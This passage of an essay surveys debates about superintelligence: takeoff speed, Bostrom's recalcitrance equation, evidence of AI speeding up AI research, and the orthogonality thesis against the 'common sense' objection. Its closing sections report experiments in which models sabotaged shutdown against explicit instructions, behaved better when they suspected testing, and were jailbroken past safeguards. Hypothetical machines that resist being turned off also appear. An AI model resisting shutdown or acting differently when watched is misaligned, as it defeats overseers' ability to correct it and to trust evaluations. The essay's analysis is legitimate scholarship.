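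Whether a machine is conscious also affects what people owe it. Bensinger compared a superintelligence to a bear. Hikers can predict what a bear will do and keep away from it without deciding whether it is conscious, but the answer affects how they should treat it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that an artificial being that differed from people in no morally relevant way would deserve similar consideration, and that its makers would probably owe it something extra for creating it. Searle could agree, since he thought an artificial brain with the right causal powers would be conscious, but he would deny that a program alone could entitle a machine to such consideration.

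Whether computers can be conscious also matters to the books' own arguments about which futures are worth hoping for, beyond the danger. Bostrom imagines a technologically magnificent society with no conscious beings left to enjoy it, and he regards this as a catastrophe even though nothing has gone wrong with the engineering. He also worries that a superintelligence might simulate people in enough detail that they suffer, then delete them by the billion. If Searle is right, no program could suffer in this way, but handing the world over to computers would be much more likely to produce the empty society.

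Tegmark's scenario in which people accept machines as their descendants also leaves open whether the machines would be conscious. Parents may be consoled that their children will outlive them, but few would take comfort in being outlived by machines that experience nothing. Whether replacing people with flourishing digital minds would count as an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense also depends partly on whether those minds would experience anything. The question is even more pressing for a person who has their brain copied into software in the hope of surviving, because if Searle was right, the copy might not be conscious.

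## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can grow without limit

Searle denied that computers have any intelligence of their own. Other critics allowed that machines might be intelligent, but doubted that their intelligence could rise rapidly in the way Bostrom described. His fast takeoff requires that a machine can keep gaining intelligence, that the gain brings power over the world, and that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Critics disputed all three claims, and a reader can reject one and accept the others.

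### Whether there is a single scale

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He called its opening chapters the best survey he had seen of the routes to superhuman intelligence, but objected that the rest of the book treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single value. He expected Bostrom to defend this as a simplification, but argued that too much of the book's argument depends on it, especially the claim that a machine would pass quickly from human to superhuman ability.

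Davis pointed out that people can measure brain size and processor speed, but nobody knows how either relates to intelligence across species. Bostrom, following Eliezer Yudkowsky, had observed that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a man. Davis agreed but denied that a machine would therefore cross the smaller gap quickly. Researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares, because people like him are rare.

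Kevin Kelly, who had argued with Muehlhauser over Lanier's essay, went further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He compared Bostrom's picture of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, with fish on a low rung and people at the top. He argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each animal combines several kinds of thinking that vary separately. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expected hundreds of new kinds of artificial mind, many better than people at something but none better at everything, because engineers must always trade one strength against another.

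*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, used the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw and hit. The blogger was worse at all three than every major-league centre fielder, so one player can be better than another even though the job takes many skills. A reader commented that everyone knows which skills a centre fielder needs, but there is no agreed list for intelligence.

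In his 2019 article on the experts who dismissed the risk, Russell answered Kelly by pointing out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, yet the chimpanzees' survival depends on us. A machine could likewise be worse than people at several things and still be better at the ones that determine who controls whom.

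Kelly also argued that no known physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence probably has a limit, and asked why people might not already be at it. The books' argument can still hold if the limit is well above human ability. In mathematics, at least, people working without machines had not reached the maximum, since the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, remained open until Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026.

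MIRI's February 2015 reply to Davis, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, pointed out that Bostrom never called intelligence infinite and that he described his equations as "intended for illustration only". In a note, Bostrom suggested representing a mind's abilities as a surface in a space of many dimensions. He also wrote that learning that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455 would tell us almost nothing about what it could do, since it might just be very good at intelligence tests.

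MIRI preferred a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, which avoids the word "intelligence". If people can build systems that program better than people do, and those systems can build still better programmers, then any other reasoning skills that go along with programming skill should also increase rapidly, unless something gets in the way. This version works without a single scale of intelligence, but only if the abilities improve together. A machine might become brilliant at writing code while hardly improving at understanding people, and MIRI listed this possibility among the questions that defenders of Bostrom's argument have to answer.

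Davis's objection is therefore stronger against a fast takeoff than against the possibility of superintelligence. If abilities develop separately, there may be no single day on which a machine reaches human level. CITP expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one respect after another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a later paper on this unevenness, uses Susan Schneider's term "savant" for systems that are superhuman in a few areas and far below people in others. It rejects the assumption that AI must progress in a line from narrow skill to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. Uneven progress might give people more warning, but not if AI research is among the skills machines master early.

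### Whether any intelligence is general

In a 2017 essay on the impossibility of an intelligence explosion, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, gave a mathematical reason to doubt that intelligence can be general. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems, and inferred that intelligence is always specialised. Human intelligence is specialised for human life, he argued, and a human brain put into an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

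Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the theorem averages over worlds without any order, and we do not live in one. He illustrated this with ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One predictor always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it sets the chance of heads on the next toss at

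(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 2/3. Within a few hundred tosses it predicts nearly as well as the fixed predictor does on its own coin, and it can also learn any other bias. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a probability of 1/3 for heads, while a person spots the pattern and predicts each toss almost perfectly.

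None of these predictors can beat chance on a fair coin, as the theorem implies. But some work in many more of the orderly situations in the world, which is the sense of "general" the argument relies on. Yudkowsky added that people can walk on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because the regularities they rely on hold there too. Chollet was right that no mind is good at every conceivable problem, but the theorem does not show that human minds are close to the most general possible.

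### Whether intelligence brings power

Bostrom compared people with gorillas, assuming that a modest advantage in intelligence gave people control of the planet. Davis replied that much larger increases in brain size and complexity earlier in evolution had brought no such control. Bostrom expected the relation between a superintelligence and people to be like that between people and mice. Davis asked, "What if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice.

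He had a similar doubt about speed. If one computer runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one does; it just takes ten times as long.

MIRI replied that saving time was exactly what worried Bostrom. He had noted that a millionfold speed-up over the brain is physically possible, since light travels over a million times faster than nerve signals. At that speed, artificial scientists no cleverer than human ones could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. People could eventually do the same work, but too late to compete. MIRI also thought elephants were a poor guide, because no two animals differ in anything like this way.

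How much a faster mind would achieve depends on how much of its work is thinking. Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that nobody can learn how cells age just by reading and reflecting, because cells have to live through the experiments. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider to learn anything new. Computer simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving things out, and researchers have to check them against reality.

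The benefit of faster thinking depends on how much of a project is spent waiting for experiments. Suppose a project takes ten years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting. A mind a million times faster would still need just over five years. If waiting took up only a hundredth of the project, the same mind would finish in a little over five weeks.

Yudkowsky accepted that such losses would occur. He guessed that running AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster, without any new physics or biology experiments, might speed up their progress fifty times. That implies they now spend only about 2 per cent of their time on things that faster thinking cannot speed up. The estimate is more plausible for AI research, where many experiments are computer programs, than for medicine. A machine might therefore improve itself much faster than it could cure cancer or build weapons, but Bostrom's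 scenario requires it to do more than improve itself. MIRI conceded to Davis that if a discovery required a huge accelerator, building it might take most of the time, and people could keep watch during construction.

Another explanation of human power is culture. Katja Grace ran an online reading group on *Superintelligence* in 2014. When the group discussed Davis's objection in *Superintelligence 8*, one participant questioned whether people's advantage came from general intelligence, and suggested that people may have pulled ahead because they became better at storing knowledge and passing it on. Another thought that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to a modern person with the internet. Someone replied that early humans had still spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did.

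Chollet also attributed most of human ability to culture. He wrote that a clever person raised in the jungle is only a hairless ape, and that if brains alone gave people power, those with exceptionally high IQs would already have taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that people differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds. For example, no human could reinvent the strategy of the board game Go alone and then beat the world's best players, but DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself.

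AlphaGo Zero needed nothing from the outside world because Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games. Its success refutes the claim that human talent marks the limit of what one mind can achieve alone, but it does not show that a machine could gain political or military power in the same way. The cultural explanation is also less reassuring than it seems. If people rule because they share knowledge, machines that can read most of what people have written and copy what they learn to one another already have much of that advantage.

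### Bostrom's equation in three cases

The remaining objection is that self-improvement would slow down instead of running away. Bostrom's equation, which Wilks had called decorative, is useful for seeing what the two sides disagree about:

dI/dt = O/R

Bostrom's equation relates intelligence, optimisation power and recalcitrance. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a post on an online forum, argued that he defines optimisation power only in terms of the other two, which makes the equation empty. Grace likewise took the equation to be true by definition. If so, it cannot settle anything until someone says how optimisation power and recalcitrance will change.

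Suppose that the machine does all the work of improving itself and that its effort is equal to its intelligence, so *O* = *I*. Suppose also that *I* starts at 1. There are then three simple possibilities:

- If recalcitrance stays at 1, the equation becomes dI/dt = I. Intelligence grows exponentially, as I = eᵗ.
- If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, so that R = I, the two cancel and dI/dt = 1. Intelligence grows in a straight line, as I = 1 + t.
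- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = I². The solution is I = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1.

| Time | Constant recalcitrance | Rising recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 5 | 148 | 6 | none |
| 10 | 22,026 | 11 | none |

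One of Bostrom's own curves reaches infinity after eighteen months, though he added that it would stop applying as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. No real machine would reach infinity, so in such a model it means only that growth becomes extremely fast before something outside the model interrupts it.

Neither the table nor the equation gives units for time, so one unit could be a week or a century. Exponential growth can be slow. At 3 per cent a year, a quantity takes about 23 years to double. Constant recalcitrance therefore gives a fast takeoff only if the doubling time is also short.

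The choice of scale also matters, which brings back Davis's objection. If someone measures the machine in the constant column by one plus the natural logarithm of its intelligence, its scores become 1 + t, the same as in the rising column, though the machine has not changed. Kelly had unknowingly run into this problem when he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential progress. Kurzweil replied that AI rises by levels, each of which takes exponentially more effort than the last, so exponential effort adds levels at a steady rate. Kelly took this to be almost the opposite of an explosion. But whether it is an explosion depends on what a machine can do at each level and how soon it gets there.

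### Which case is likely

Grace's *Superintelligence 6* summarised Bostrom's reasons for thinking recalcitrance might be low around human level. Researchers might be missing only one last insight. A machine that had just learned to read well could absorb the whole internet, and its owners could make it more capable by buying more computers. Bostrom also expected the machine's success to attract money and staff. After what he called the crossover, when the machine did most of the work of improving itself, its growing ability would help it improve further.

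Grace set the argument out in ten steps and did not think it worked. She suspected that researchers would already have used the easy gains before machines reached human level, since a machine would probably learn to read by reading much of the internet. Those gains could also be made only once. That left Bostrom relying on a huge increase in effort, but effort increases in many fields without one project outweighing all the others.

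She used Google to illustrate how far away the crossover might be. If the company made its search engine 10 per cent faster, its own staff might save only 0.05 per cent of their working time, because they might spend only 0.5 per cent of it searching. The next improvement would then arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback becomes strong only when a company's products do most of its employees' work. A general AI might do that, but a program that excels at one part of research would not.

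The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the matter with Yudkowsky at length, disputed that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. His objection applies even if recalcitrance is low. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, but rival projects can use the same software, they all speed up and none of them takes over. Bostrom's scenario requires the leading project to keep its gains to itself, and to gain more by doing so than it loses by not trading with everyone else.

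In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with four chess masters leading them. Yudkowsky concluded that many human brains combine badly because people can only talk to one another slowly. The game shows that a crowd's ability is not the sum of its members' abilities. But it is weak evidence against Hanson, because the crowd only had to choose one move at a time, whereas an economy divides up work that no individual could do alone.

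Others argued that recalcitrance would rise. It might do so because a system makes the easy improvements first and then has to search longer for each new one. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) showed that if effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, growth settles to a steady rate. Benthall's claim that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance is too strong, since Grace's summary shows that Bostrom expected it for better diets, for drugs that improve thinking and eventually for most other methods.

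Benthall then looked at prediction, which any intelligent system needs. A system that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting with better assumptions, or getting better data. Its calculations can't become more than perfectly accurate, and its hardware limits their speed. It can improve its starting assumptions only by learning from data, which it has to get from the world. Benthall concluded that a machine could not undergo an intelligence explosion merely by rewriting its own code.

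Benthall was right that a machine needs hardware and data, but Bostrom expected it to acquire both. The limits on accuracy and speed also matter only when a system gets near them, and Benthall did not show that existing systems are near. Yudkowsky compared arguments of this type to saying that a supernova is harmless because its heat is finite.

Chollet gave historical examples of processes that build on themselves: better robots build better robots, empires use their armies to gain bigger armies, and scientists use science to do more science. None of these has grown explosively, he said, because bottlenecks appear elsewhere in the system and rivals push back. He thought physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, although each generation of scientists had better tools.

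Yudkowsky answered that world economic output has grown exponentially, which contradicts Chollet's claim that self-improving systems cannot grow that way in practice. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single machine to have the same trouble. This is the weakest part of his reply, because ideas may be getting harder to find, in which case a machine would face the same difficulty. Still, Chollet's examples all involve human minds of roughly constant ability, and the dispute is about what happens when minds improve.

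The dispute has since become more exact. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a model from economics in which AI does the research and a fixed stock of computers runs it. AI's efficiency *A* then grows at a rate proportional to

A^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers add after allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if β is larger. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and growth is faster than exponential. Swapping the two values makes the exponent 0.8 and growth slower than exponential. Bostrom's defenders in effect assume the first pair of values, and Chollet assumes the second.

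The same paper adds a condition that Bostrom's equation leaves out. Growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time needed to build each new AI shrinks towards zero. If a generation always takes three months, there are four generations a year however large the gains are. If each takes half as long as the one before, starting at three months, infinitely many would fit into six months. Training runs and experiments take time, so the halving would have to stop at some point, though there could still be a very fast rise before then.

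### AI in AI research

Researchers can now look for the feedback directly, because AI does part of their work. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

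METR also analysed OpenAI's published figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

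Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. This resembles Grace's example, since automating much of the work saves little time if people remain the bottleneck. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

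The results from Anthropic count against Chollet's view that better artificial minds would make no qualitative difference to the pace of AI research, and they make Kelly's doubts about accelerating progress look dated. But they do not show which column of the table describes the world. When AI starts to do research, it adds to the total effort, so progress speeds up for a while even if recalcitrance is rising. The columns for constant and rising recalcitrance also differ little at first, with values of 1.65 and 1.5 halfway through the first unit of time. A single doubling of pace fits either column, and companies were also spending more on computers over the same period.

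The evidence does not show one project outrunning the rest of the world, which Hanson doubted could happen. Several companies use AI in their research, so the feedback is not confined to one of them. But if progress speeds up, a six-month delay leaves a rival further behind in ability than it did before. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to know whether equal improvements keep arriving sooner when spending on staff and computers stays level. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

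## The objection that an intelligent machine would have common sense

The critics of a fast takeoff doubted that a machine could pull far ahead of people. Others thought that if one did, its own intelligence would keep people safe. Russell had asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate control system, whose job was to return carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels, decided that the solution was to reduce the human population to zero. These critics answered that a machine clever enough to kill everyone would be clever enough to know that nobody had meant that. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

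1. To defeat humanity, a machine would have to understand people very well.
2. A machine that understood people very well would know that nobody who asks it to fix the climate wants everyone dead.
3. A machine that knew this would not kill everyone.
4. So a machine able to defeat humanity would not kill everyone to fix the climate.

Knowing what people want is different from caring about it. Critics usually argued that an intelligent machine would know what people want, and assumed that it would then behave well.

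### Clever machines that make foolish mistakes

David Leslie, who reviewed *Human Compatible* for Nature in October 2019, found several of Russell's examples absurd. In one, a household robot roasts the family cat to feed a hungry child. In others, an AI gives everyone tumours so that it can find a cure for cancer quickly, and a machine suffocates humanity while making the oceans less acidic. "One struggles to identify any intelligence here," he wrote. He blamed Russell's definition of intelligence as choosing actions that achieve one's objectives. According to extracts on the review site Book Marks, he thought Russell came close to admitting that this leaves out much of what intelligence is, and he concluded that AI's creators needed reining in more than any future machine did.

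The machines in Leslie's examples do not all go wrong for the same reason. A robot might roast the cat because it doesn't know how families feel about their pets, and a robot that ignorant is no threat to humanity. The machine that treats the oceans may do so even though it knows that people need to breathe.

The same month, Mitchell took up the climate example in her New York Times essay *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. Bostrom had defined a superintelligence as something much smarter than the best human brains, even in "general wisdom and social skills", yet Russell's machine would lack ordinary common sense. Mitchell thought this combination came from a mistaken picture of intelligence, in which a machine gains all the flexibility of a human mind while staying as literal as a computer.

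In a 2017 essay on mistaken predictions about AI, Brooks agreed that software can pursue the wrong thing, as when websites showed him advertisements for flights to a city he had just bought a ticket to. He attributed this to bad design, not great intelligence. But he thought the real world would never produce a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had given it, yet unable to understand the problems it was causing them. He also dismissed calls for mathematical proof that a machine's goals match ours, since people have lived with horses for thousands of years without proving theorems about them. Horses are stronger than their riders but cannot outwit them, so they are a poor guide to the machine Bostrom described.

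Davis argued most openly from understanding to good behaviour. He thought that learning what people today consider ethical was "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine would need this knowledge to follow a story and to manipulate people as Bostrom feared, because anyone who seems completely amoral is bad at winning people over. He could not see why it would be technically difficult to get a machine to follow human morality once it understood it. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people, all dead so that the machine could not tamper with their opinions, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

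### Knowing and caring

Bostrom had already granted that the machine would know what its programmers meant. In one of his examples, an AI has the goal of making people smile and achieves it by interfering with their facial muscles. Grace summarised his explanation in *Superintelligence 12*, another post for her reading group, saying that the AI understands its programmers' intentions but its goal is to produce smiles, not to carry out those intentions. A commenter in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* attributed the same view to Yudkowsky. In the example given there, a machine with the goal of making humans happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. It listens to their protests and understands that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but continues anyway.

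People can understand the process that made them and still have no wish to do what it favoured. Natural selection made sex pleasant because it led to reproduction, but people who learn this do not turn against contraception. The comparison comes from a MIRI research agenda that the researcher Matthew Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023).

The philosophical basis for this reply goes back to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact about what people want without coming to want any of it.

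Russell wrote that Hume had refuted the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system would develop the right goals on its own. He presented the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom's version of Hume's position. He gave the example of a self-driving car, which will go to any address its passenger chooses. Making the car a better driver will not make it start refusing addresses that are divisible by 17.

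To say that Hume refuted this objection is too strong, since Kant disagreed with him about moral motivation and philosophers still argue about it. Bostrom was more careful, writing that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from Hume but does not need him, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them.

Russell replied to Brooks that such a machine is inevitable, given how Brooks sets up the case. If the best plan for reaching the goal causes problems for people, the goal must have left out something they value. The machine may be well aware of the problems, but they do not count as problems by its standards. This answers the claim that understanding would prevent the harm. But Brooks had also called it foolish to think technology would evolve this way, which is a claim about what engineers would build. Russell's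 argument assumes the machine already exists, so it can't show that anyone would build one.

Davis's point about manipulation counts against his own argument. A con artist has to understand what his victims consider decent and trustworthy, and he uses that understanding to rob them. A machine that understood morality well enough to manipulate people could also use that understanding against them.

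His question about the technical difficulty is harder to dismiss. The usual answer was that programmers would have to give a machine its goal while it was still too simple to understand morality. Bostrom wrote that any definition of a moral term would ultimately have to be expressed in machine operations and the contents of memory registers. Davis thought this sounded like the 1960s arguments that no machine could be intelligent because all it does is manipulate registers. In an essay Barnett quotes, MIRI's Rob Bensinger considered the suggestion that programmers tell a young AI to adopt good values once it is clever enough to understand them. He replied that somebody would have to write that instruction in code before the machine could understand the words. By the time it could, it would already have some other goal and a reason to keep it.

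### Whether goals and intelligence develop together

Mitchell went beyond the complaint about common sense, arguing that human intelligence is an integrated system whose emotions, desires and sense of self cannot easily be separated from its reasoning. In her view, if anyone ever created a generally intelligent machine, its objectives would develop along with the rest of its intelligence because it would live within human society. Engineers could not insert them. She cited Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered, "perhaps not." A person's neurons carry out fast calculations, but the person cannot use them to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might be equally unable to use its own circuits, in which case it would not combine a human mind's flexibility with a computer's precision.

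Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reached a similar conclusion by examining the word "intelligence". They reduce the case for existential risk to two claims: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. They accept both claims but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine would escape human control because it had general intelligence, meaning all the abilities of a human mind and more. But only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end, can be combined with any goal. A person with general intelligence can also examine a goal and give it up. Even someone raised with no aim except counting grains of sand could come to ask whether this was worth doing.

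Defenders of Bostrom might reply that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough. Müller and Cannon answer that existing chess and Go programs have superhuman instrumental intelligence and threaten nobody, because they cannot consider anything outside the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to think about things like its electricity supply and its opponent's weaknesses. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to follow orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may lose a battle on purpose to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that could think like the general would stop short of asking whether its own goal was a good one.

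Müller and Cannon illustrate the objection with an imaginary, vastly improved version of the program AlphaGo. In the books' story, this machine can work out that it cannot win at Go if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But it apparently cannot work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

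Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine could consider all of these thoughts without accepting them. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If a machine values only winning at Go, then by its own standard of value it is also false that killing everyone would be bad even if the machine won just as many games. The machine could agree that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments or causes suffering, and still see no reason to care.

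The machine could also ask whether to change its goal, but it could only compare goals by the standard of the one it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which choice led to more paperclips, and would normally keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to smash the paperclip maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser agrees, the other machine will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximiser changes its goal, but only because this produces more paperclips.

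The example of the general supports Häggström more than it supports Müller and Cannon. She gives up the battle to win the war, so her flexibility about a smaller goal comes from her commitment to a larger one. A machine could be just as flexible about electricity and money without questioning what they were for. There is therefore a reason for the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary.

Häggström acknowledged that his reasoning was partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable final goal of this kind. The reasoning fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and whoever discovers them is bound to act on them. He doubted that all three conditions hold. Even if they did, people might not be safe. Bostrom discussed the possibility that the true morality calls for as much pleasure as possible, in which case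 a perfectly moral machine would turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure. Davis had a similar worry about letting a machine search for an ultimate morality. He said he would feel safer with a machine that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

So Müller and Cannon do not show that the argument for existential risk is invalid. But Häggström shows only that a brilliant machine with a foolish goal is a coherent idea, which does not answer Mitchell's claim about how general intelligence comes about in practice. Russell's example of the car does not answer it either. A car's destination is independent of its driving skill because engineers designed it to accept any address, and Mitchell denies that anyone could design a general intelligence that way. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism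 Forum, makes a related complaint, accusing Bostrom's side of a "switcheroo" in which they defend orthogonality as a theoretical possibility and then rely on it as though it showed that hostile AI was likely.

Mitchell's position has weak points. She wrote that she could not prove that general intelligence is inseparable from human limitations. In an interview with Harris in *Existential risk from AI* (2021), she said she would bet that no machine could reach human intelligence without growing up in the human social world. Harris asked whether sociopaths were a counterexample. She replied that they grow up among other people and are not devoid of emotion or social life, though they have some deficit and can do great damage. Her reply supports Harris's point, because if a person can grow up in society, function well in it and still do great damage, a social upbringing does not guarantee good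 values.

Harris also suggested that the real danger was a solution whose harm was much less obvious than killing everyone. Mitchell had not seen that subtlety in Russell's arguments, but she called it a good counter-argument. Her own example was Bitcoin, whose brilliant inventors wanted to decentralise money. They may not have foreseen the environmental cost of mining it, and common sense would not have helped them much.

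Goals and intelligence could also be connected more loosely than Mitchell thinks. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea of treating a machine's goals as moving over time and settling at certain points. They could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if every intelligent mind is drawn to the true morality. Between these extremes, there might be several stable sets of goals, some good for people and some terrible. Mitchell could then be right that intelligence shapes goals, but engineers would still have to make sure that a machine ended up with one of the good sets.

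### What language models changed

In 2014 and 2019 these arguments were about hypothetical machines and could not be tested, because no real machine understood ordinary requests well enough. Language models now do. A current chatbot will discuss energy and forests if someone asks it how to bring carbon dioxide back to pre-industrial levels, and it can explain why killing everyone is not an acceptable answer.

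Barnett argued in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 should change the minds of MIRI's researchers, because it usually did what he intended and not just what he literally said. Yudkowsky had once described a genie that, asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, throws her out. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

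Barnett did not accuse MIRI of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He separated three achievements that are easy to confuse:

- An AI might understand human values but keep its knowledge to itself, or lie about it.
- It might tell people, on request and about as reliably as an ordinary person, which outcomes are good and which are bad.
- It might care about bringing the good outcomes about.

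Barnett thought MIRI had described the second and third goals as hard, and that GPT-4 came close to achieving the second. But in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he allowed that GPT-4 might be lying about its motives, or might predict human morality without caring about it.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the complexity of human wishes mattered because shaping a machine's preferences is already difficult, and it becomes harder and more dangerous when the intended preferences are complicated. Another reply compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which is easy to arrange but doesn't give a powerful machine any reason to act on the answer. Barnett's supporters objected that a person on the phone would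 be too slow and would lack the context for each decision, whereas a language model could be part of the machine's thinking.

Some of this dispute is about who said what before 2017, which matters less than the change in timing. Bensinger's reply about code assumed that a machine would get its goal before it could understand one. Developers of language models reverse that order. They first train a model on a huge amount of text, from which it learns what people mean and value, and only then train it to behave in particular ways. One commenter pointed out that when developers train a model on human feedback, the part that scores its answers can start as a copy of the language model, with everything that model knows. A developer could now try Davis's instruction about admirable dead people, which he said would require an AI with a very powerful understanding. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded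 that they had not expected machines to understand language so well so early.

This weakens the books' examples of machines that cause disasters by taking a wish literally, but it does not show that the later training makes a model care. Vojta Kovarik, a commenter, thought that existing models did care about people's preferences, but that the problem had always been to make powerful AIs care *robustly*, including in new situations and under much greater pressure to succeed. He said he would change his mind if developers could make models that users could not "jailbreak", or talk out of their safeguards, without relying on separate filters. Jailbreaks are also a problem for Mitchell's argument, because a model that a user has talked into helping with something harmful understands people as well as it did before but behaves differently.

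Language models support part of Mitchell's view. As she expected, they acquired a good deal of common sense from human culture, along with their other abilities. But they learned it from text rather than by growing up among people, and most of the training that shapes their behavior comes later, so their goals and understanding are at least partly separable.

### Models that understand an instruction and do something else

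Barnett distinguished two reasons somebody may fail to do what you want. Your instructions may not capture what you meant, or the person may not want to follow them. The books' best-known examples are of badly chosen goals, while the 2025 experiments produced cases closer to unwillingness.

Vague instructions do not easily explain the sabotage in Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown tests, since some models did it against explicit instructions. Those models may have been weighing the instruction to finish their tasks against the instruction to allow the shutdown, rather than ignoring instructions altogether. Still, the sabotage does not show that they failed to understand the instruction, any more than it would for a person who read "do not touch this switch" and disabled it to get more work done.

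Stronger evidence comes from Schoen and colleagues, who found that models behaved better when they suspected they were being tested. A model that had misunderstood what people wanted would make the same mistake whether or not it suspected a test. The difference suggests that these models could often tell which actions people would object to, and sometimes took them anyway. Davis overlooked this possibility when he inferred that a machine that understood morality would follow it.

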